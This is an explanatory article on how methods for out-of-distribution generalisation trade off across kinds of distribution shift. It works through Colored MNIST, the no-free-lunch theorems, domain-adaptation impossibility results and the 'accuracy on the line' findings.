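# Trade-offs between kinds of distribution shift when improving out-of-distribution generalisation

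## Kinds of distribution shift and what counts as a trade-off

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data a machine-learning model learned from and that of the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital may buy a scanner with a different contrast, or a driverless car may encounter snow for the first time. An unchanged model usually makes errors at a higher rate after such a shift. Accuracy on new data from the training distribution is called in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on data from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution accuracy.

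Distribution shifts come in several kinds, and a training method that raises accuracy under one kind may have no effect under another, or may lower accuracy there. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for raising out-of-distribution accuracy, many of them as general solutions. They disagree about how often a method that helps under one kind of shift does harm under another, partly because they use "trade-off" for three different findings.

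### Changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x)

Write x for the input, say a picture, and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and label, and a shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, lists the three standard kinds of change that follow from this. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, in an epidemic more patients have the disease, but the disease looks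 the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, as when a forum tightens its rules and a post that used to be acceptable now counts as abuse. Both papers define concept shift with P(x) fixed, while Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines it as any change in P(y|x).

These three kinds of shift are not independent. Suppose 80% of people with a disease cough and 10% of people without it do. If a tenth of patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has a 47% chance of having it; if half of them do, the chance is 89%. Changing P(y) with the cough rates fixed therefore also changes P(y|x). Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift arguably the most popular assumptions, notes the criticism that either one alone is insufficient for common tasks,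 and studies a kind of shift that arises when one follows the other.

A more important limitation here is that the scheme treats x as a single block. A picture has many features, such as shape, colour and background, and most of the debate about remedies concerns which of these a model relies on.

### Shape and colour

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe each picture by a list of attributes. They assume that the process that turns attributes into pixels stays the same and that only how often each combination of attributes occurs changes.

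Suppose a model has to classify pictures of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Shape is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across the domains considered. A domain is one source or condition of data. Colour may be a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but that relation can change.

Correlation shift is a change in how a property seen in training relates to the label. For example, most high digits might be red in training but green in deployment, or colour might no longer be related to the label. Wiles and colleagues test the milder version, in which the correlation disappears.

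In diversity shift, which Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift, the test data contain values of a property that never occurred in training, such as blue digits. They also require at least two colours in training, because a model trained only on red digits cannot learn that colour can change while the label stays the same.

In low-data drift, attribute values that were rare in training become common. For example, one in a hundred digits might be green in training, but half of them in use. The difficulty is that the model has trained on few green digits, whether or not green predicts the label. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen values as the extreme case of rare ones.

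Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the terms "diversity shift" and "correlation shift" in *OoD-Bench*, which gives formulas for measuring both and produces diversity shift by adding blue to coloured digits. The terms have since been used more loosely. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) also counts rare variations as diversity shift, and notes that one task can contain both kinds of shift, as when the training data has a strong colour correlation and only a few hard examples that contradict it.

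### The families of methods

Six families of training method recur in the literature.

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, and it is the usual baseline.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs, for instance recoloured or cropped ones, so that the model meets more variation.
- Pretraining starts from a model that has already learned from a large and broad collection of other data.
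- Adversarial training uses inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, so as to raise the model's error.
- An invariance penalty is a term in the training loss that punishes the model's internal representation for varying with the domain or with a named attribute.
- Worst-group training (GroupDRO) minimises the error of the worst-served group or domain instead of the average error.

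Each of them relies on a guess about what will change. Recolouring the training digits is likely to help if colour is going to vary, but to hurt if the label depends on colour.

### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. It is built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Low digits are labelled 0 and high digits 1, then a random quarter of these labels are flipped to give the final labels. Each image is coloured to match its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except in 20% of cases in one training domain and 10% in the other. In the test domain the exceptions make up 90% of cases, so the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

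A classifier that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every domain, because label noise makes a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. One that uses only colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label. The table below compares the two, and its rows for 95%, 75% and 50% are hypothetical.

| Colour agrees with label | Colour rule | Shape rule | Effect of dropping colour |
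|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 75% | −20 points |
| 90% (training domain) | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| 80% (training domain) | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 10% (test domain) | 10% | 75% | +65 points |

Dropping colour lowers accuracy by 15 points under one test distribution and raises it by 65 under another, and it makes no difference when colour agrees with the label 75% of the time. Combining the two cues more cleverly does not remove this trade-off. At 90% agreement, colour is three times as likely as shape to be right when the two disagree, so the best possible classifier follows colour.

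Real networks come fairly close to these figures. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network trained by ERM scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The colour rule averages 85% over the two training domains, and no rule can beat that on new pictures from those domains, so the extra 2.4 points must come from fitting noise in the training set. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. A network trained on the coloured images with invariant risk minimisation, the penalty the paper proposes, scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

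The families of methods behave differently on the same dataset because they use these accuracies differently. ERM favours the rule with the higher average accuracy, which is colour, at 85% against 75% for shape. Worst-group training favours the rule with the higher accuracy in its worst domain, which should also be colour, at 80% against 75%. An invariance penalty should favour shape, because the shape rule's accuracy is the same in each domain while the colour rule's varies between 80% and 90%. This fits the test-domain accuracies that Ye and colleagues later measured, which were 29.9% for ERM, 32.5% for worst-group training and 60.2% for invariant risk minimisation. Their ERM figure is higher than 17.1%, probably because they chose each method's settings using test-domain accuracy.

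Whether colour is spurious depends on the dataset. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version in which colour keeps a fixed relation to the label and the digit does not. Converting the images to greyscale removes a misleading feature from the original dataset, but it would remove the core feature from the flipped one.

Correlation shift, too, can be a change in P(y|x) or in P(x) alone. In the original dataset P(y|x) changes. Among pictures such as a red 7, whose shape and colour both point to the label 1, 96% carry that label in the 90% training domain and 25% do in the test domain. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds a variant in which colours are first assigned at random and a selection step then favours some pairs of digit and colour. Colour agrees with the label at the same rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, but P(y|x) stays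 constant, so this is a covariate shift. Knowing that a method handles covariate shift is therefore not enough to tell whether it handles a spurious colour.

### Three findings that go by one name

In its most familiar sense, a trade-off is a loss of in-distribution accuracy in exchange for better out-of-distribution accuracy. The greyscale network, for example, loses about 14 points on the training domains but reaches 73% on the test domain. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives a related trade-off in theory. In its error bounds for two robust training schemes, a stronger robustness setting makes the model less sensitive to shift but adds a regularisation penalty. These bounds do not show whether robustness to one kind of shift reduces robustness to another.

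A trade-off in the strict sense occurs when one change to a model raises accuracy under one shift and lowers it under another, relative to the same baseline. The Colored MNIST figures of −15 and +65 do not quite qualify, because the 15-point loss occurs at 90% agreement, which is one of the training conditions. The 95% row does qualify, because colour predicts the label better there than in any training condition, which is also a correlation shift, and dropping colour lowers accuracy by 20 points.

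A strict trade-off can exist without any in-distribution loss. Suppose a digit dataset has no label noise, and colour and shape each predict the label perfectly in training. The colour rule and the shape rule then both score 100% on new data from the training distribution. The shape rule is more accurate if the digits are recoloured at random (a correlation shift), but the colour rule is more accurate if the digits keep their colours and are blurred beyond recognition (a diversity shift). Switching a model from colour to shape therefore improves its accuracy under the first shift and lowers it under the second, without changing its in-distribution accuracy. Conversely, a model can lose a few points of in-distribution accuracy and still do better under every shift tested.

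Adversarial training is one practical setting where researchers look for strict trade-offs. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that the effect of adversarial perturbations on accuracy under a spurious correlation depends on how strong the correlation is and how easily the features separate the classes.

The third finding is a rank reversal, in which the better of two methods under one shift is the worse under another. Wiles and colleagues report a clear case. Averaged over their datasets, augmentation by a network that learns to change attributes of images did best under correlation shift, while pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did best under low-data drift. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which shift is expected, although on average both improved on the ordinary network under both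 shifts.

A strict trade-off always involves a rank reversal between a method and the baseline. A rank reversal between two other methods is not a strict trade-off if both beat the baseline both times, as they did there. Ye and colleagues found that worst-group training and VREx, which penalises differences in error between domains, ranked above ERM on datasets dominated by correlation shift and below it on datasets dominated by diversity shift. This is closer to a strict trade-off because ERM is the baseline, but the two groups of datasets differ in much besides the kind of shift, and separate models were trained on each dataset. The clearest evidence for a strict trade-off would come from experiments with one training set, one change to the method and two test distributions, where the differences are larger than the variation between training runs. Few experiments were set up that way.

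A benefit that fails to carry over from one shift to another is often treated as a trade-off, but it is a weaker observation. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn by trial and error. They find that the ranking of methods varies with the part of the environment that changed, and warn that strong results under one shift do not establish robustness under others. A method that helps under one shift and has no effect under others fits that warning without making performance worse under any of them, though it may take more computing time.

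### Four views

Researchers draw four broad conclusions from this. Some hold that no universal method can exist. As Zhao remarks, a predictor can be perfect on everything observed in training and arbitrary elsewhere, unless we make assumptions that relate the new distribution to the old one.

Others answer that the shifts that occur in practice are not arbitrary, and that some methods help under many of them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls for a model that does better under all types of shift at once. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports that a method designed for label shift also performed well when the mix of subpopulations changed and when the data shifted over time, although its formal guarantee does not cover all such changes.

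On a third view, models can avoid the trade-off by relying on causal structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* treats invariance as the main feature of causation, so a model that relies on causes and ignores what is merely correlated with them should keep working when those correlations change.

The remaining view is that inductive biases have to suit the task. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the training data equally well. Ye and colleagues therefore advise investigating the shift before designing an algorithm, and Wiles and colleagues favour adaptable methods that can use knowledge of the shift, rather than one algorithm for every possible shift.

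## The no-free-lunch argument against a universal method

Much of the support for the claim that no universal method can exist comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, a group of impossibility results from the 1990s. They show that all learning algorithms do equally well under a particular measure of error and a particular average. The popular summary, that all algorithms do equally well on average, leaves out these conditions, and both matter when applying the theorems to distribution shift.

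### Wolpert's theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs outside the training set. Most of learning theory instead uses the error rate on all inputs, including those in the training set.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, a study of what these results mean for the justification of machine learning, state the theorem precisely. In its simplest form it concerns a finite set of possible inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1. A target function f assigns every input its true label. A learning algorithm A is any fixed procedure that turns a training set S into a classifier A(S), which then assigns a label to every input. The training inputs can come from any distribution P(x), as long as some inputs remain unseen. For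 every learning algorithm,

average over all f of E_S[error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2

The average gives every possible target function the same weight, and E_S is the expected value over training sets. In a version for noisy labels, each input's probability of having label 1 is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

The no-free-lunch argument applies to every learning algorithm, including absurd ones. Cross-validation is the common practice of holding back part of the training data and choosing the algorithm that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation chooses the algorithm that makes the most errors on that part, yet it has the same average off-training-set error as cross-validation.

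The equality depends on measuring loss by counting errors. Wolpert found that with other losses, such as squared error, some algorithms are better than others without any assumption about the target. For example, if labels are 0 or 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 per input, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

### A case with eight inputs

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that pictures of digits differ in only three ways: the digit is low or high, its colour is green or red, and its stroke is thin or thick. That makes eight possible pictures. The training set contains five of them:

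- low, green, thin: label 0
- low, green, thick: label 0
- low, red, thin: label 0
- high, green, thick: label 1
- high, red, thin: label 1

Two methods label all five training pictures correctly. The shape method uses only the digit. The majority method predicts label 1 when a picture has at least two of the features high, red and thick, and label 0 otherwise. On the three unseen pictures, in the order of the table below, the shape method predicts 0, 1, 1 and the majority method predicts 1, 0, 1.

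Three labels are still open, so eight target functions agree with the training data.

| True label: low, red, thick | True label: high, green, thin | True label: high, red, thick | Shape method, number correct | Majority method, number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
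| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | | Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any two methods would tie. Each unseen picture has label 1 in four of the rows and label 0 in the other four, so any answer is right in half of the rows. Over three pictures, every method therefore averages 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 correct, including one that always answers 0 or tosses a coin. The spread of scores is also the same for all methods that give definite answers: three correct in one row, two in three rows, one in three rows and none in one row.

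The same count holds for any other labels on the five training pictures and any other choice of training pictures. Averaging over training sets therefore doesn't change it, which gives the theorem.

### Why every win has a matching loss

The table also shows a stronger result than equal averages. When any two methods A and B are trained on the same data and there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right on each unseen input where their answers differ.

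Suppose we flip the true labels of only the marked inputs. The training set has not changed, so both methods give the same answers as before. But B is now right on every marked input that A had right, and vice versa, so if A was ahead by two inputs, B is now ahead by two. A second flip restores the original labels, so the target functions fall into pairs, and each pair contains either a win for A and an equal win for B, or two ties.

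In the table, the shape method wins 2–0 when the true labels are 0, 1, 0 and loses 0–2 when they are 1, 0, 0. It wins 3–1 when they are 0, 1, 1 and loses 1–3 when they are 1, 0, 1. The other four rows are ties. Schaffer published a version of the result in 1994 and called it a conservation law for generalisation performance.

In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert argued from this kind of result that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a rule that fits the training set to do well outside it. Anyone who uses such a rule is making an assumption about the physical universe, usually without stating it.

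### From unseen inputs to shifted inputs

The theorem involves no distribution shift. The test inputs come from the same P(x) as the training inputs, excluding those in the training set. In ordinary learning this exclusion makes little difference, because nearly every test input is new anyway. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, off-training-set error and ordinary error then differ by at most about one in a million.

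Ordinary learning assumes that old and new data come from one distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that most statistical guarantees rest on this assumption. Distribution shift violates it. Under a diversity shift, such as the appearance of blue digits, the test data may consist entirely of unseen inputs, however much training data the old distribution supplies.

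The same calculation applies to a test distribution Q(x). A method's test accuracy is the sum of Q(x) over the inputs it labels correctly. If Q covers only unseen inputs, and all labellings of those inputs count equally, each input contributes half its weight on average, so every method has an average accuracy of 1/2. If a share w of the test data consists of inputs from the training set, and their labels are noise-free and unchanged, a method that remembers those labels has an average accuracy of w + (1 − w)/2, which is 75% when w = 1/2.

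Concept shift extends the argument to familiar inputs, because their labels can also change, as they do for most red 7s in the test domain of Colored MNIST. If the test labels could be anything, regardless of the training labels, average accuracy on familiar inputs would also be 1/2.

The strongest form of the no-free-lunch argument against a universal method is that for every shift under which a new method beats ERM, there is another shift under which it loses by the same amount. The second shift has the opposite labels wherever the two methods disagree. This has the form of a strict trade-off between two test distributions.

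### When the labels stay fixed

However, those two test distributions differ in their true labels. In the table, the shape method wins 3–1 only if thin green high digits have label 1 and loses 1–3 only if they have label 0, and the same pictures cannot have both labels in the same world.

Suppose instead that the true labels are fixed and only P(x) changes, as in covariate shift without label noise. For any test distribution Q,

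accuracy of A − accuracy of B = Q(only B errs) − Q(only A errs)

where "Q(only B errs)" is the share of the test data that B gets wrong and A gets right. If A errs only where B also errs, the last term is zero under every Q. A is then never less accurate than B, and it is more accurate whenever the test data include inputs that only B gets wrong. For example, if the three open labels in the table are really 0, 1, 1, the shape method makes no errors at all, and no change in the mix of the eight pictures can put it behind. The pairing argument has no grip here, because there is only one target function.

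This condition is hard to meet, though. If the true labels are 1, 1, 0, only the shape method gets thick red low digits wrong, and only the majority method gets thin green high ones wrong. The majority method therefore does better on a test set of mostly thick red low digits, and the shape method does better on one of mostly thin green high digits. Any two large networks will probably each make some errors that the other avoids, if only on a few pictures, so some conceivable covariate shift would reverse almost any ranking. But the shifted test set may consist of the same few pictures repeated many times, which nobody expects to encounter.

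### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

A possible way around the no-free-lunch argument is to use data from the new distribution. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of scans from its new scanner before any doctor has diagnosed them. Domain adaptation means learning from data with one distribution for use on data with another, and many of its methods use unlabelled samples like these.

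In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked what such a learner has to assume about the relationship between the two distributions. The assumptions they examined include that the unlabelled distributions are close to each other, and that some classifier available to the learner has low error on both.

Neither of these is enough alone. For example, a forum that tightens its rules may receive exactly the same posts as before. The distance between the unlabelled distributions is then zero, but many labels have changed, and it is impossible to tell which from unlabelled posts, however many there are.

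The pairing argument also works under the other assumption, that one classifier is perfect on both distributions. Suppose noise-free digits are all red if high and green if low in training, and the colours are swapped in the test data. If the label follows the digit, the shape rule is perfect on both distributions, and if it follows the colour, the colour rule is perfect on both. P(y|x) stays the same in either case, so this is also a covariate shift. The learner receives the same labelled training pictures and the same unlabelled test pictures in the two cases, but every true test label is reversed. The unlabelled data therefore cannot distinguish the cases, and a method with accuracy a in one has accuracy 1 − a in the other.

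With both assumptions together, guarantees become possible. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of lecture notes, presents a bound for a classifier trained on the old distribution, which has the form

test error ≤ best test error in the class + sampling term + 2 × labelling difference + 2 × distance

The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. The labelling difference is the average gap between the old and new labelling functions. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the labelling function is unchanged and the distance is 0.05, the shift adds at most 10 percentage points to the bound. If the distributions don't overlap, it adds 200 points, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

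Learning can succeed even when the bound guarantees nothing. When colour agreement in Colored MNIST goes from 90% to 10%, the distance is 0.4 and the labelling difference is about 0.71, so the bound allows any error rate. The greyscale network still reached 73% accuracy after that shift. Its designers had supplied the missing assumption themselves by removing the colour.

Even under strong assumptions, the problem can require many samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) make very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, and consider a small class of classifiers that includes one with no errors on the new task. The number of samples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they study, however, most of these samples can be unlabelled ones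 from the new distribution.

These results are more useful for distribution shift than Wolpert's average because they concern particular assumptions that researchers can examine. In a 2010 talk, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning*, Ben-David asked which notions of similarity between tasks are enough to give meaningful error bounds.

### The objection to the uniform average

The oldest reply to Wolpert, which Rao, Gordon and Spears made in 1995, is that there is no reason to assume the uniform average describes the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote them as saying that giving equal weight to every classification of unseen cases defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

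We can check the objection with the eight pictures. Giving equal weight to all labellings is the same as choosing each picture's label by tossing a fair coin, so the labels of five pictures carry no information about the other three. More labelled pictures would not help. Someone who had seen a million different sevens labelled 1 should still give even odds on the label of the next seven. All methods are equal under this average because there is nothing for any of them to learn.

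The result also holds for some non-uniform averages, but only those that keep a certain symmetry between labellings. Wolpert's answer was that as many weightings of the target functions favour A as favour B, so anyone who prefers A has to show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this just assumes uniformity again, this time over weightings, and that it is Wolpert who has to justify the assumption. They also doubt that the idea of an objective probability distribution over learning problems makes sense at all.

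In their view, a weaker statement still holds: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. They cite a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014). If the training set contains at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, every algorithm has a task on which its expected error is at least 25% while another algorithm makes no errors.

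This weaker statement does not require averaging, and it is enough to rule out a method that is best under every conceivable shift. But it is a worst-case result, so the task may be constructed to defeat a given algorithm. Changes of scanner, season or user population are not constructed that way. Writing a 7 in blue ink, for example, does not change its label or make it random.

### Low complexity in data and networks

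In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that broad learning is possible because real data and neural networks both tend toward low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Random data almost never have a short description, since fewer than one bit string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

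Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables and for both photograph collections, the compressed labels and network together took far less space than the plain list of labels. That would be almost impossible if the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

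They then looked for the same preference in the networks. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on these images. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the tables had no such structure. The networks still did well, and a theoretical bound based only on the simplicity of the learned solutions accounted for most of their performance.

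Language models gave similar results. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

This evidence rules out the uniform average as a description of ordinary learning problems. It bears less directly on distribution shift, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails. A preference for simplicity helps somewhat, because a rule that treats blue digits like red and green ones is simpler than one that gives every blue digit an arbitrary label. But several simple rules often fit the training data. In the noise-free digits, where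 shape and colour both predict the label perfectly, the colour rule almost certainly has the shorter program, since checking a pixel's colour is easier than recognising a digit. A preference for simplicity would then select colour, which fails as a predictor when the colours change, unless the label really does follow colour.

Their case for automatic model selection has the same limit. They calculate that when one chooses among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, the validation error will be within 3.4 percentage points of the test error with more than 99% probability. The calculation assumes that validation and test data come from the same distribution. With the noise-free digits, the shape rule and the colour rule both score 100% on validation data, so validation error gives no basis for choosing between them.

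Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless show in one experiment that combining two models can overcome a rank reversal. GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better on the CIFAR collections, and ViT-B/16, a much larger one, did better on ImageNet. Combining their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, gave the strengths of both. The combination could adjust to each collection because it had labelled training data from each. When a model faces a shift without labels, there is no such data for choosing between its components.

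### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every purely data-driven algorithm has an inductive bias, but deny that this leaves all algorithms equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms, they argue, take two inputs: the data and a model, which is where the user states what to assume. ERM, for example, needs a set F of candidate classifiers as well as a training set. The guarantee for ERM is then relative to F. With n independent training examples from the test distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

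√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that chose the candidate with the most training errors would approach the worst classifier in F at the same rate.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this result is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, even though the theorem gives the two algorithms the same average error. Under the uniform average, with enough data, the best and the worst candidates in F both have error rates very close to 50%, so choosing the best candidate is still the sensible policy but gains almost nothing. Whenever F contains a useful classifier, ERM has a clear advantage.

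Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect the no-free-lunch argument with Hume's problem of induction. Hume held that all learning from experience depends on the uniformity of nature, a principle nobody can justify without circularity. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. For distribution shift, this means nobody has to show that shifts in general are benign. A hospital needs a reason to think that its new scanner changes contrast but not the signs of disease, and a forum needs a separate reason for its own shift. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that these local reasons also need support, so the problem of induction remains.

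Their defence of ERM does not by itself extend to distribution shift. The guarantee requires independent examples from one fixed distribution, and they note that this requirement can be relaxed only slightly. To justify a method under shift in the same way, its user must also assume something about what may change. Someone who uses an invariance penalty, for instance, assumes that whatever is stable across the training domains will also be stable in the test data.

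A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so choosing one reveals very little about what its user assumes. Many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and nobody has written down how the training procedure selects among them. The selection may matter little on new data from the training distribution, but under a shift it can determine whether the network relies on shape or colour.

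### What the theorem implies about trade-offs

The pairing argument proves that any change to a model that alters even one of its predictions lowers accuracy under some conceivable shift, namely one where the old predictions were right wherever the two versions differ. A method can therefore help only under some assumption about which shifts will occur, even if its designers do not state it. No method can help under all possible shifts, but the argument does not rule out a method that helps under most of the shifts that hospitals or driverless cars encounter.

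By the same reasoning, a strict trade-off always exists if one counts every conceivable shift, so a user cannot infer from its existence how large or likely the harm is. Theorems about narrower families of methods, such as those that enforce a fixed independence constraint, can be more specific because they also restrict how the data are generated.

With fixed labels, the earlier formula shows that the effect of a shift also depends on which pictures a new method corrects and which it newly misclassifies. Suppose that the method corrects 900 of the baseline's errors on 10,000 varied pictures and introduces 100 new ones, a gain of 8 percentage points. To cancel the gain, a shift would have to increase the frequency of the 100 newly misclassified pictures ninefold relative to the 900 corrected ones. This is unlikely to happen by accident if the 100 pictures have nothing in common, but a dirty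 lens could cause it if they are all blurred.

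## The case for methods that help under many shifts

Supporters of general methods think the shifts that models face in practice, such as new cameras, later years or different lighting, have much in common. An image of a zebra has the same label at dusk or from behind, so a model that handles such changes in one place should also handle them elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Accuracy on the Line* that a diverse range of shifts may share common phenomena, in which case improving in-distribution accuracy would also improve performance out of distribution.

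### Why one method might help under several shifts

Data augmentation widens the range of inputs in training. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, and randomly changing the colours of the training images makes an unfamiliar stain one of many variations that the model has already been trained on. Miller and colleagues tried this on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images that tests whether a model can detect breast cancer in slides from a new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably on average and varied much less between models. However, the colour changes were meant to imitate the differences between hospitals, so part of the gain came from knowing what would change.

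Pretraining can supply variation that a small dataset lacks. A wildlife camera photographs every animal from the same spot, while the photographs in ImageNet come from many viewpoints. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised scores on both familiar and new wildlife cameras and changed the relationship between the two scores. With satellite images, which are always taken from directly above, pretraining raised both scores but did not change the relationship. They conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet makes models more robust to new viewpoints, which only the wildlife task requires, but they did not test this.

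Better features can also raise accuracy under several shifts at once, and Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how. Labels are +1 or −1. Inputs are lists of d numbers, scattered around a point μ for one label and around −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

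Φ(s), where s = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, and s measures how well the weights line up with the real difference between the classes, relative to the noise. Now suppose a shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also moves μ a fixed distance in a random direction. The new accuracy is

Φ((α/γ)s + small term)

The small term shrinks like 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy (s = 2) falls to about 91.9%, and one with 84.1% (s = 1) falls to about 75.8%. The better classifier stays ahead, as it would for any other positive α and γ.

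This only works if the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that the pattern can break down when an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction. The pairing argument in the no-free-lunch debate uses such an adversary. Colored MNIST doesn't fit the model either, because its colour cue reverses while its shape cue keeps its strength. In the model, the whole signal shrinks by the same factor.

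### Accuracy on the line

To study real shifts, Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours. They tested each model on new data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted its out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy.

Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. For many shifts, the points on this scale lie almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution results that the line accounts for.

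| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent random noise in each pixel | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
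| Computer-drawn objects | New background textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

In the cases they examined closely, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

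The CIFAR-10 rows are the most useful for studying trade-offs because they have the same training distribution but several test distributions. A change that clearly raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 will nearly always also raise it on the newly collected photographs, the ImageNet photographs and the foggy images. Models on these lines can show a strict trade-off between the three shifts only where their accuracies differ very little.

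This is good evidence that models that do better in-domain also do better under many shifts, but weaker evidence that any technique makes models robust. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which studies language models, calls this source of correlation trivial and removes the effect of in-domain performance before correlating results on different shifted test sets. The lines for the newly collected photographs also lie below the diagonal, so even the best models lose accuracy under that shift.

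### The exceptions

Miller and colleagues list several exceptions to the linear trend, including random noise in each pixel, for which R² was 0.44. When they used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which the linear trend holds if the covariance of the data changes only by a constant factor.

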